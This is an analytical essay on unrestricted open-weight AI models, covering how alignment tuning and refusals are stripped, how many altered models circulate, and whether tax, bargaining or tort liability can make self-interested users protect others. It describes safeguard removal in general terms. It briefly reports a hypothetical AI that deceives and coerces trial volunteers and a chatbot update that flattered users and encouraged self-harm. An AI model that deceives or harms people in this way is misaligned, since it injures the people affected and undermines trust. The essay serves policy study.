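# Unrestricted AI models, self-interested users and harm to others

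## What is the case for leaving AI models unrestricted?

An unrestricted AI model is a language model that no longer refuses requests, or never refused them, and whose use nobody monitors. Thousands are free to download, and some run on an ordinary laptop. Some programmers, researchers and company heads think the public is better off with such models, or at least with models that anyone can alter, than with AI that a few companies control. They argue first that people use tools for their own ends and few of those ends involve hurting anybody, so a tool that does what its user wants will mostly do useful or harmless things. Critics reply that this argument holds only where harm falls mainly on the people who choose to cause it.

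### Base models, alignment tuning and open weights

Every chatbot begins as a base model, which developers train on trillions of words and word fragments to predict what text comes next. Because a base model does little more than continue text, it may follow a question with an answer or with a list of similar questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called alignment tuning, which makes it follow instructions, behave as they intend and refuse some requests. Much of this training consists of worked examples. The programmer Eric Hartford explained in *Uncensored Models* (2023) that if the example answers include refusals, the model learns when to refuse and how to word the refusal.

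According to research reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), models acquire most of their core knowledge as base models, before alignment tuning, and developers struggle to remove it afterwards. Alignment tuning therefore changes the answers a model will give much more than the knowledge it contains. A model that refuses to discuss poisons still contains whatever it learned about them from its training text.

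Companies usually add restrictions outside the model as well. They filter prompts and answers, watch for signs of misuse and ban some customers. These measures depend on keeping the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, on servers the company controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the advantages of such models. An organisation can run the model privately, without sending data to its maker, and can adapt it to a particular job. The maker cannot later change it or take it away. Outside scientists can also examine the model's internals. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

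But developers lose control of an open-weight model once they release it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI put the old version back. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Nobody can recall those copies or see what their owners do with them.

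Refusals also don't last. Anyone who holds the weights can easily switch off external filters and can alter the model itself so that it stops refusing. Some researchers are trying to embed safeguards so deeply that removing them would cost nearly as much as training the model again. As of November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) could still only repeat the conclusion of February's *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this work is promising but hard to make robust. Casper and colleagues state more bluntly that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make removing them laborious.

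An open-weight model may still have restrictions, but any competent person who wants to remove them can do so and share the result.

### How many unrestricted models exist

Many people have shared AI models after removing their safeguards. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for exchanging AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as altered in this way, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, broadcast in May 2026, put the number of models altered by one popular method at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

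Other counts are higher or lower depending on what they include. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed among Hugging Face releases from January 2024 to early March 2026, plus 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on home computers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), used a wider definition that includes models which never had safeguards, and counted 11,598. The most popular model in that count, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unmodified base model that its maker released without any moderation mechanism.

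These numbers are small compared with the total on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories there in November, which would make the 6,500 about one in five hundred. But that ratio is a poor measure of use, since any number of people can use a single file. Twenty-five of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had each been downloaded more than a million times.

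Removing a model from Hugging Face also does little. The site prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and in early October 2026 it took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose creator had marketed it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that the same creator continued to offer other altered versions of GLM-5.3 and of Kimi K3.1. Takedowns are even less effective because different accounts make and repackage the models. According to 10a Labs, at least 1,055 accounts produced the altered models, and a mostly separate group repackaged them, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. One of those three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of what it published still circulate.

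The skill needed to remove safeguards used to limit the supply of unrestricted models. Producers released about 89 original models a month until November 2025, when a free tool automated the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as partly reassuring that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and its main concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But users' lack of skill no longer offers much reassurance, because they can now download a model that somebody else has already altered.

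Nobody really knows what people do with unrestricted models, since the models run on private machines. The best available proxy is the software that programmers build on them and publish. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools and document processing 16% each, and erotic role-play and storytelling a smaller share. The researchers classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. Both sides of the debate could cite these figures, but they are weak evidence for either. An AI model classified the applications, no human checked its work, and the malicious category included content that merely exploits the absence of safeguards. The number of published programs is also a poor guide to how many people run them, or why.

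### The argument in four premises

The case for leaving all this alone is stronger when its parts are laid out separately:

1. Users know their own interests better than anyone who would restrict them.
2. Users bear the results of what they choose to do.
3. Destructive aims are rare.
4. People who come under threat can defend themselves with the same tools.

Therefore wide, unrestricted use goes well on balance.

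The argument rests mainly on premises 1 and 2. People who know what they want and bear the consequences of their own mistakes have both the information and the motive to use a model sensibly, and they have more of each than a company that blocks their requests. Premise 3 covers people who want to cause harm, against whom this offers no protection, and premise 4 covers what they then do.

The conclusion is that the total benefits exceed the total harms, so it allows for some harm. Its defenders can admit that criminals will write better scam messages with unrestricted models and still hold that the novels, security audits and private medical questions outweigh them. To refute the argument, critics have to show that the harms outweigh the benefits. A list of abuses, however long, doesn't show this by itself, though a single large enough harm would.

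### What the advocates argue

Advocates argue most persuasively for premise 1. Hartford gives the example of a novelist who finds that many models will not help write characters who torture and murder. Hartford also objects that alignment tuning spreads the values of one company and one country to everybody else, and argues that every interest group should have its own model. These arguments rest on the claim that people should control the models on their computers as they control their toasters: "It's my computer, it should do what I want."

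Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reaches a similar position on political grounds in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of August 2026. He writes that democracy and economics have shown there is no single answer to what makes the best life, so people should decide for themselves what to do with superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. He complains that a leading model would not help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents because it treated standardized testing as unethical. He thinks an AI agent should share the goals of the person using it, not those of the company that made it. This argument doesn't depend on a theory about criminals, because refusals also deny help to honest users, whom the company often cannot tell from dishonest ones.

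The advocates have less to offer on premise 2. Hartford's essay ends by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are with a knife, a car or a lighter. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, applies the same idea to policy. He wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI but not its development, because the law normally punishes the person who misuses a general-purpose tool rather than its maker. Both arguments are about blame, but premise 2 requires a large borne share, which is the fraction of the harm that falls on the user who chose it. A user can be responsible for a harm that falls mostly on someone else. A man who stabs a stranger is responsible and may go to prison, but the stranger is still wounded.

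Howard states premise 3 most plainly: "most people are not Bad Guys." He expects most people to use AI to create and to protect. He compares wide access to AI to the bets of the Enlightenment, when reformers considered giving everyone an education or a vote. Opponents such as Joseph de Maistre answered that people were too wicked to be free, but later events did not support this view. The comparison works for most uses of AI, but one reason it is safe to give everyone a vote is that a single malicious voter can do almost nothing alone.

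Zuckerberg is more cautious when he applies premise 3 to biology and chemistry. He observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. He also grants that there are few precedents and asks for "additional humility".

Premise 4 gets the most attention, and Zuckerberg supports it with two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when the richer side can often buy better counsel. Similarly, if only one person had a superintelligent cybersecurity expert, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use that expertise to harden every system. On this view, people with competing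 interests check each other, and the danger comes from inequality between them.

In court, lawyers argue opposing sides of the same question before a judge, so equal skill roughly cancels out. Computer security is different because it improves only if defenders find and repair the holes before somebody else gets in. Zuckerberg's argument here relies on defenders having an advantage rather than on equality. He writes that they will have more computing power than attackers, and in some cases better models, and he makes it a general rule that society must keep the balance of resources on their side. This premise is easier to defend than number 4 as stated, but it is also more demanding, since somebody has to make sure it stays true.

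The technology industry made a similar argument a few weeks earlier. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. It adds that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities, as open-source software has done. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signing companies at 235 by early August, with OpenAI a late addition. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within three days with a warning about cyber and biological attacks. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software to people who run open models, so there is some reason to check their argument, though not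 to dismiss it.

### The fear of concentrated power

Nearly all of these texts also contain an argument about what would happen if models were restricted, which depends on none of the four premises. Howard, who sets it out most fully, argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, even a pen, will never do harm. So the only way to prevent misuse of a model is to deny people direct access and offer the public a narrow, supervised service. But the people inside the company would still have the whole model. If AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, everyone who cares about money or power will try to get it too, and weights are just numbers, easy to copy once somebody has bribed or blackmailed an employee. Society would end up divided between those rich or ruthless enough to have full access and everyone else.

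Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the free tool that now produces many of the altered models, made much the same argument to NPR. He said that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will be locked in forever. In *Zuckerberg*, a report by the news site Axios that appeared with the essay, Zuckerberg said centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss.

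This is a serious argument, and it would hold even if premises 2, 3 and 4 were false, because an open ecosystem that does considerable damage might still be preferable to a handful of firms or governments with unchecked power. It does require the damage to stay below some limit, which it does not specify.

### Where the advocates stop

Few advocates defend every premise. Weidmann, who told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely turns a model into "an answering machine", probably comes closest. Hartford, by contrast, thinks it is clearly good that popular public chatbots resist dangerous questions, and wants unrestricted models for people who run their own. That distinction has become less clear since 2023. 10a Labs found 110 applications with links to the messaging service Telegram, where people with no technical knowledge can now get answers from unrestricted models, much as they would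 from a public chatbot.

Howard concedes that open source is "not a silver bullet" and supports rules for high-risk applications and for any automated system connected to sensitive infrastructure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), an academic paper, argues against restricting access but recommends protections including safety evaluations before release and deployment in stages. It also acknowledges that users can strip a model's safeguards at little cost.

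The signatories of the July letter admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of them at release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They defend open weights but never defend removing a model's refusals. With present techniques, though, developers can't release a model's weights and prevent people from removing its refusals. George Kurtz, whose security company CrowdStrike was among the original signatories, complained in November that frontier capability was now available to anyone, whatever their intent, with no guardrails.

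Zuckerberg keeps more limits than his rhetoric suggests. He says agents should serve their users, but within "legal and safety boundaries". Meta's independent directors are to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He wants laboratories to keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models and to help the police identify people who try to misuse them. Helping the police in this way is in some tension with his promise of a private mode that even Meta cannot see into. He also wants governments to control dangerous physical materials and approve new treatments faster.

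One of his concessions does not work for open weights. He writes that if harmful biological cases begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". A company that runs a model on its own servers can do that quickly. But Meta announced along with the essay that it was opening the weights of one new model, Muse Glimmer, and would soon open those of a version of another, Muse Spark 1.2. Once people have downloaded those weights, Meta can change only what it releases later.

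### Which premises the objections attack

None of the three main objections disputes premise 1. Someone can know exactly what they want and still want something terrible.

Catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause mass death or damage across a society, is an objection to premise 2. Nearly all of the harm falls on people who did not choose it, so the user's self-interest does little to prevent it.

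One objection to premise 3 is that a single malicious user among millions can be enough to cause harm. On this view, the rarity of destructive aims doesn't make anyone safe, because a released model also reaches the few people who have them.

Critics of premise 4 argue that defence may not grow as fast as attack. Giving both sides the same model helps defenders only if finding a weakness lets them fix it in time, which may be the case for software but not for a biological virus.

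## When does a user's self-interest protect other people?

A user's self-interest protects other people only to the extent that harming them would also harm the user. Someone who asks a model for an investment plan has a strong reason to check it before putting money in. Someone who runs an untested program that might knock out a hospital's computers has much less reason to be careful, unless they feel a moral duty or fear legal penalties. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. Most of the remedies they have developed over the past century assume that somebody can find the person responsible, measure the harm and collect payment. All three can fail when the person uses an unrestricted model on a private laptop.

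### The user's test and society's test

Suppose that someone is deciding whether to use a model for a particular purpose. Let *b* be the benefit to that person. Let *h* be the expected total harm, meaning the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. Let *s* be the borne share, the user's fraction of *h*. A purely selfish user goes ahead when

*b* > *s* × *h*

but society as a whole gains only when

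*b* > *h*

If the user bears all the harm, *s* is 1 and the two tests are the same. Assuming that users bear the results of their choices, as premise 2 does, is the same as assuming that *s* is close to 1. When *s* is smaller, some uses attract the user although society would be better off without them. These are the uses where *b* lies between *s* × *h* and *h*.

If a use gives the user a benefit of 100 and has an expected harm of 1,000, society loses 900 when it goes ahead. The user compares the benefit only with their own part of the harm, so they proceed whenever the borne share, *s*, is below 0.1. At a borne share of 0.05, the user bears 50 of the expected harm and has a net gain of 50, while other people lose 950.

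The share of the harm that the user bears, *s*, also limits the total harm a selfish user will accept to 1/*s* times the benefit. If *s* is one half, a selfish user will never do more than twice as much harm as the use is worth. If *s* is one in a million, a selfish user would accept almost two million dollars of harm for a benefit of two dollars.

This model is crude, and some of its simplifications favour the user. A use that earned the user 1,100 and cost a stranger 1,000 would count as acceptable, even though the stranger never agreed to it and might not be compensated. The model also assumes that users know *h*. People may well be the best judges of their own interests, but that doesn't help them predict what a piece of code will do to a hospital they have never visited.

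The model also understates the good that users do, because it leaves out benefits to other people. A programmer who uses an unrestricted AI model to find a security hole in widely used software, and publishes the fix, may help thousands of people who never pay for it. If we call these outside benefits *B*, society gains when *b* + *B* > *h*. Selfish users ignore *B* just as they ignore other people's losses, so they will also do too little of some valuable things. In a 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan relies heavily on outside benefits to argue against the strictest liability rules for AI developers.

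Free access can do more good than harm even when users bear little of the harm they cause. Suppose 1,000 people use a model harmlessly and gain 100 units of benefit each, while ten others gain the same amount but each do 1,000 units of harm. The benefits total 101,000 and the harms 10,000, even though self-interest did nothing to stop the ten. One further use with an expected harm of 200,000 would reverse the result. The externality objection is therefore strongest where a single person can do very large harm.

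### If the catastrophe would also hit the user

For very large harms, advocates can reply that anyone who risks destroying the world also risks their own life. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil grants that destroying the world is bad for whoever does it, but points out that their own loss is smaller than the loss of eight billion lives and all future civilization.

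US regulatory agencies value the prevention of one death at roughly $10 million. At that price, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone costs the user about $10, so a selfish user would take the risk for $11. The same risk costs the world's 8 billion people about $80 billion in total.

If a disaster would kill the user, self-interest gives them no more reason to avoid it when it would also kill many more people. The user loses one life whether the total death toll is ten or eight billion.

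Weil gives a corporate version in which a company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. On the figures above, the company's expected gain is $50 billion and the world's expected loss is $80 billion, not counting future generations. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that many people put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%, but acknowledged that they might mean AI development in general rather than any one system.

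Self-interest deters users more when they are more likely to be harmed themselves. At a probability of one in a thousand, the user's own expected cost is $10,000, more than most uses of a chatbot are worth. Self-interest is therefore a fairly good guard against acts that will probably kill the person who commits them. It is a poor guard against small risks, even though these add up when many people take them. It doesn't guard against catastrophes that happen somewhere else, since someone who shuts down a distant country's power grid may bear none of the harm.

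Conscience protects other people much better than self-interest does. If a user gives each stranger's life one thousandth of the weight of their own, they would value avoiding the one-in-a-million risk at about $80 million, and hardly any use of a model is worth that much. This is probably why most people would refuse the $11. But that reasoning no longer relies on self-interest. It requires users to know about the risk and care at least slightly about strangers, so it extends premise 3, that destructive aims are rare, to claim that complete indifference is rare too.

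### Users who want the harm

So far the harm has been a side effect that the user would happily avoid. For a malicious user the harm is the benefit. To put this into the model, let *w* be the satisfaction that the user gets from each unit of harm. The user now acts when

*b* + *w* × *h* > *s* × *h*

If *w* is greater than *s*, the harm is itself a reason to act, and a larger harm is a better reason. Somebody who bears a tenth of the damage and values it at a fifth will prefer to kill a thousand people rather than a hundred. Even a borne share of 1 won't stop a person whose *w* is above 1, such as an attacker who is willing to die in the attack. (Few people would count such satisfaction as a benefit to society, so it has no place in the test *b* > *h*.)

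Thieves and fraudsters also do harm on purpose, but they differ from people who want mass death for its own sake. A fraudster who takes $1,000 gains only what the victim loses, and the victim also loses time and peace of mind, so society is never better off. But the fraudster wants the money, not the victim's distress, and would stop if fraud no longer paid. A high enough chance of prison can therefore deter a fraudster, while someone who wants mass death may not respond to any incentive.

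### Taxing harmful uses

The oldest remedy comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that market prices leave out some of the costs of an activity and that the state can correct this with a tax. The ideal tax equals the harm to others, which in the model is (1 − *s*) × *h*. With this tax, the total cost to the user is *h*, so the user's test becomes the same as society's. In the example with a borne share of 0.05, the tax is 950, and the user, who stands to gain 100, decides against the activity without a ban.

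A Pigouvian tax appeals to people who like markets, because users stay free to choose and those with a good enough reason will pay. It works best where the harm is easy to measure. Weil, a former advocate of carbon taxes, told AXRP that two people who each emit a ton of carbon dioxide at the same time do the same damage, so the government can charge both the same price. But two AI systems of equal size can pose very different risks, depending on how much work their makers put into safety.

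The problem is worse with users because, to get the incentives right, the government would have to charge each user according to what that user was going to do, which it cannot know. Suppose one of a model's ten million users will do $10 billion of damage with it. The average harm is $1,000 per user, but a tax of $1,000 each would drive away the novelists and hobbyists, while the attacker would pay it.

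Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, favour AI taxes in general but recognise much of this difficulty. They define an externality as an uncompensated cost that the person or firm causing it does not fully bear, and count cyberattacks and catastrophic risks as examples. They note that it is hard to forecast who will carry out cyberattacks and which of a model's abilities they will exploit. They call the probability of catastrophes and the expected harm "inherently speculative". They are more optimistic about taxing data centres, where utilities already measure the electricity and water that a tax could cover.

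Some of the taxes that Faivre and Cen discuss could make matters worse. A tax on each token, the unit of text that AI companies bill for, would raise the price of models that run on a company's servers but would not apply to models that people download and run at home. This would give users another reason to switch from a monitored service to an unmonitored copy. Faivre and Cen foresee a similar problem with companies, which might avoid a tax on outside services by moving the work in-house. A windfall tax on AI profits would at least apply to the largest developers, but a careful firm would pay as much as a careless one with the same profits.

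One proposal is to tax harms that are hard to reverse close to their source, such as the open availability of powerful models without guardrails. This is sensible because nobody could collect the tax later. But a firm may pay the tax and release the model anyway. That is fine if the tax correctly reflects the harm and the money can repair it, but neither is likely with a pandemic.

### Bargaining with the people at risk

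Ronald Coase, another economist, argued that people can often solve such problems themselves if bargaining is easy. In the running example, the user stands to gain 50 and everybody else to lose 950. The others could offer the user 200 to drop the plan, and both sides would be better off. If the others instead have a legal right to be left alone, the user must buy their consent, which would cost at least 950, far more than the user would gain. The legal right affects who would have to pay, but the harmful use doesn't happen in either case.

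Bargaining is usually expensive in practice, because the people affected have to find one another, agree on a price and enforce the deal. In the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI agents could remove most of this cost. In one example, an agent for a family whose child has asthma sets a price for driving a diesel truck down their street, and the truck's agent instantly decides whether to pay or take another route. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and set a single price for letting a factory pollute. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics paper on AI agents in digital markets, also predicts that these agents will dramatically reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and making deals.

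Compensation could work for some side effects of AI use. For example, a person whose agent sends thousands of requests to a small website could pay its owner for the load. Krier admits that somebody still has to decide who starts with which rights, and that poor people may sell theirs cheaply because they need the money. But people already cope with these problems in ordinary markets.

Bargaining fails to prevent misuse because the people at risk must know about the plan in advance, and a person with a private copy of a model has no need to announce it. Even if they did know, the user could take their money and go ahead anyway, since nobody can check what users run on their own computer. Paying people not to do harm also encourages others to threaten it. Ransomware attackers already make money this way by locking victims' files until they pay, and easier bargaining would presumably lead to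 more of these attacks.

Krier writes that a person who intends to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with", and that bargaining cannot price a discovery that would let one person threaten civilization. He leaves both cases to the state, whose first job, he thinks, is to protect citizens from violence. This is a large concession, since the rest of his essay argues for less central control.

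### Damages, and users who cannot pay them

Most countries rely on a third remedy, which is to let victims sue under tort law. This law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, such as careless driving and medical malpractice. If users expect to pay for whatever harm they cause, they have the same incentive as under a perfect tax. Courts also have an easier job than tax authorities, because they set the amount after the harm, when they know who did what and how much it cost. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers liability to taxes largely for this reason. He expects AI harms to be more concentrated than those of climate change and easier to trace to a particular system.

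Damages deter people only up to the amount they can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who causes $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, so they have no more reason to prevent the accident than if it did $30,000 of harm. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof. In Shavell's model, they do risky things too often and take too little care over them, and those with very few assets take no care at all.

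In his model, leaving aside the cost of precautions, a person who is indifferent to risk should act only if the benefit exceeds the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm. But the person actually compares the benefit with that probability multiplied by their own assets. Suppose a user with $50,000 takes a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100,000, but the user expects to pay only $5. If the police have a one-in-ten chance of finding out who did it, this falls to 50 cents.

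The 50 cents reflects two separate failures, since an injurer may be unable to pay or may never be found. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticize earlier writers for treating these as the same case. With downloaded models, the two often occur together. A student with no savings can run an altered model without an account, on a machine that need not send anyone a record of its use. Damages also cannot deter an attacker who expects to die, even one who is rich and easily identified.

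Shavell reviews several ways to deal with people who cannot pay, and none of them was designed for anonymous software:

- The state can require minimum assets. As Shavell (2005) explains in a later paper, people with enough assets to cover the possible harm engage in an activity only when the benefit exceeds the expected harm. But such a rule would exclude most ordinary users from anything that could do serious damage, including many who would have been careful.
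- The state can require liability insurance, as most American states do for cars. Insurance makes even poor people pay for the expected harm, through the premium. But Shavell finds that this encourages care only if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they cannot, fully insured customers have no financial reason to take any care. An unrestricted model is by definition one whose use nobody monitors, so insurers would be in exactly this position.
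- The courts can threaten prison, which frightens people who have no money to lose. This is the main defence against fraud. It shares a weakness with damages, because punishment stops rising long before harm does. Someone who already faces life in prison for killing ten people has little more to fear for killing a million.

It would also be hard to check whether model users had compulsory insurance. Police can identify cars by their number plates and stop drivers to check their cover, but nobody can make similar checks on programs running on private computers. A malicious user would not buy insurance. In some places the policy might also be void because, as Shavell notes, courts may refuse to enforce insurance for conduct that goes against public policy.

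Still, liability for damages works fairly well for many harms of limited size. A company whose unrestricted model destroys its customers' records has an address, assets and probably insurance, and it will consider its liability before it starts using the model. Victims don't need to prove much about the model, since they know which company they dealt with. Howard's proposal to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone seems reasonable for harms like these.

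### Moving liability to developers and hosts

If users cannot pay for the harm they cause, the law can make a third party pay, as Shavell also mentions. This liability reduces risk to the degree that the third party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. The developer of a hosted model meets both conditions, since it has money and controls access to the model.

Even a large company can be judgment-proof if the harm is great enough. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, which covers about 1,000 deaths at $10 million per life. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) puts the most that insurers could largely cover at about $20 billion and describes existential risks as plainly uninsurable commercially. Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once the harm is enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further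 financial reason to avoid doing more damage.

Weil's solution, set out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is to make companies pay for the risk of catastrophes that did not happen, so that developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million together. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Each of the hundred participants therefore receives another $20 million in punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the harm they suffered.

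The idea is clever because it collects the money while the company can still pay and a court can still order it to, but the obstacles are considerable. Under current American law, a plaintiff who wants punitive damages usually has to prove malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are a large multiple of the actual harm. In Weil's example the multiple is 200. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that it may be hard to identify which small harms are related to the large risks, and doubts that such an indirect signal would make companies much more careful. It proposes instead that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on risk, though it concedes that governments would also be judgment-proof if everyone died. Like Pigou's tax, this scheme requires an estimate of the risk in advance.

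Courts may also be unable to set damages as precisely as these schemes need. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that American tort law had become so unpredictable by the 1980s that vaccine makers, day care providers and many others could not afford insurance, and some could not get it at all. Most cases end in a settlement or a dismissal, according to the paper, so courts seldom establish what happened.

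*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a liability cap modeled on nuclear power. Developers alone would be liable for catastrophes, whether or not they were at fault, but only up to a limit that keeps them insurable. The paper defends the cap by arguing that a company's solvency limits its liability anyway. Weil rejects the comparison because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe and regulators can require them to do it, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He therefore wants developers to carry the risk of the worst cases themselves or through private insurers. A cap may be adequate for compensating victims, but it removes developers' incentive to prevent the largest losses.

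All of these proposals fit hosted models better than downloaded ones. Weil's depends on near misses that end in court, and he admits that it works badly if such cases are rare. If only one dangerous release in ten led to a lawsuit, each award would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect. When the model was downloaded anonymously, even a near miss may not lead to a lawsuit, because the victims may not know whom to sue. An attack seldom shows which model helped to prepare it, and there are no company logs to search.

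A victim who does identify the model faces a long list of possible defendants. Weil told AXRP that if one company makes a model, another adapts it and a third sells it, the victim might be able to sue all three. For an unrestricted model, the list might include the original developer, the person who removed the refusals, the account that repackaged the file and the site that hosted it. The people who modify and repackage models are often known only by usernames, and their accounts can vanish overnight. Many of the popular original models also come from China, where Weil notes that American judgments wouldn't have much force without a treaty.

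That leaves the developer and the host, and legal writers disagree about the developer's liability. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving a model away free should not excuse anyone from taking due care, just as courts no longer excuse charities. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post, would divide the blame, with developers answering for their decision to release, product builders for how they deploy the model and users for deliberate misuse. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of one of its open models. But Ramakrishnan points out that American courts have generally refused to impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, on sellers of dangerous items. They hold that the danger of a gun comes from its improper use, not its sale.

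Suppose the courts did hold developers liable. An open-weight developer has the assets that Shavell's first condition requires, but it fails the second because it loses control of the model at release. Liability heavy enough to affect developers' decisions would therefore discourage them from releasing the weights of their most capable models, but it would do little about copies already in circulation.

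The host is in a similar position. If Hugging Face were liable for the altered models it hosts, it would probably delete a great many of them, but the deletions would inconvenience casual users more than determined ones.

Liability would also make hosted models more restrictive. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who asks for code that could be used to injure someone. A developer who must pay for any misuse has a strong incentive to refuse, even if this user most likely has an innocent and useful purpose, because the developer would pay for the harm and get little of the benefit. He also worries that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the dangers of their own models, and concludes that it cannot replace regulation before release. This is a problem for advocates of unrestricted models, because developer liability can protect third parties only by giving developers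 a reason to restrict their models, which relies on the company's self-interest instead of the user's.

### Which harms the remedies can bring back

A user's self-interest can protect other people when the user is identifiable, does not want the harm, and can pay for it or insure against it. These conditions hold for most of what businesses and professionals do with AI, and for many accidents caused by private individuals. A firm that expects to pay for its mistakes bears nearly all of their cost, even if the original damage fell entirely on others. It can then reasonably decide for itself whether to use a model that never refuses.

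A user's self-interest can partly protect other people from fraud and other crimes for profit. Damages rarely deter these offenders, because they hide and spend the money, but prison may if the police catch enough of them. This deterrent depends on the police rather than the model, and offenders are harder to catch when they live in another country.

Liability, insurance and bargaining cannot make a user's self-interest protect other people from catastrophes, whether these result from malice or a careless gamble. No user could pay for the damage, no private insurer would cover it, and the people at risk cannot bargain with someone they have never heard of. Punitive damages and government premiums might make the developer of a hosted model more cautious, but they have little effect on a person who already has the weights. If Weil is right in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic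 Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, the remedies would work in most cases without reducing most of the expected harm.

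## Which harms from AI use fall on the user, and which on others?

Most everyday uses of an AI model put nobody at serious risk, except perhaps the user. Premise 2, that users bear the results of what they choose to do, fits these uses fairly well. It fits the reported harms of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, much less well, because in most of those cases the victims were not using the system.

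### Who the victims are in reported incidents

Several public databases collect news stories and other reports of harm from AI. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues reviewed by hand the 499 incidents in two of these databases in which generative AI was at fault, recording whom each one harmed and why. The large majority harmed people who had not interacted with the system. Malicious use was the most common cause, contributing to 198 incidents. Hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, contributed to 56 and was the main cause of harm to users.

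Li and colleagues conclude that people who choose to use generative AI take on relatively little risk, while people who made no such choice bear most of the harm. This is close to the opposite of premise 2, but there are reasons not to treat it as a measurement of how harm is divided. Some of the harm to outsiders comes from developers rather than users. For example, 86 incidents involved the way companies collect and use training data, which no restriction on users would have prevented. The databases also record only single events that became public, such as a faked video of a celebrity. They miss gradual harms, such as a loss of critical thinking or a growing dependence on a chatbot, which Li and colleagues expect to fall largely on users.

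Who is harmed also depends on the kind of AI. Li and colleagues contrast their result with that of Velázquez and others, who analysed 639 incidents involving AI of every kind and found that the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because a car with faulty driver assistance endangers its own driver, while someone who fakes another person's voice is in no danger from the recording.

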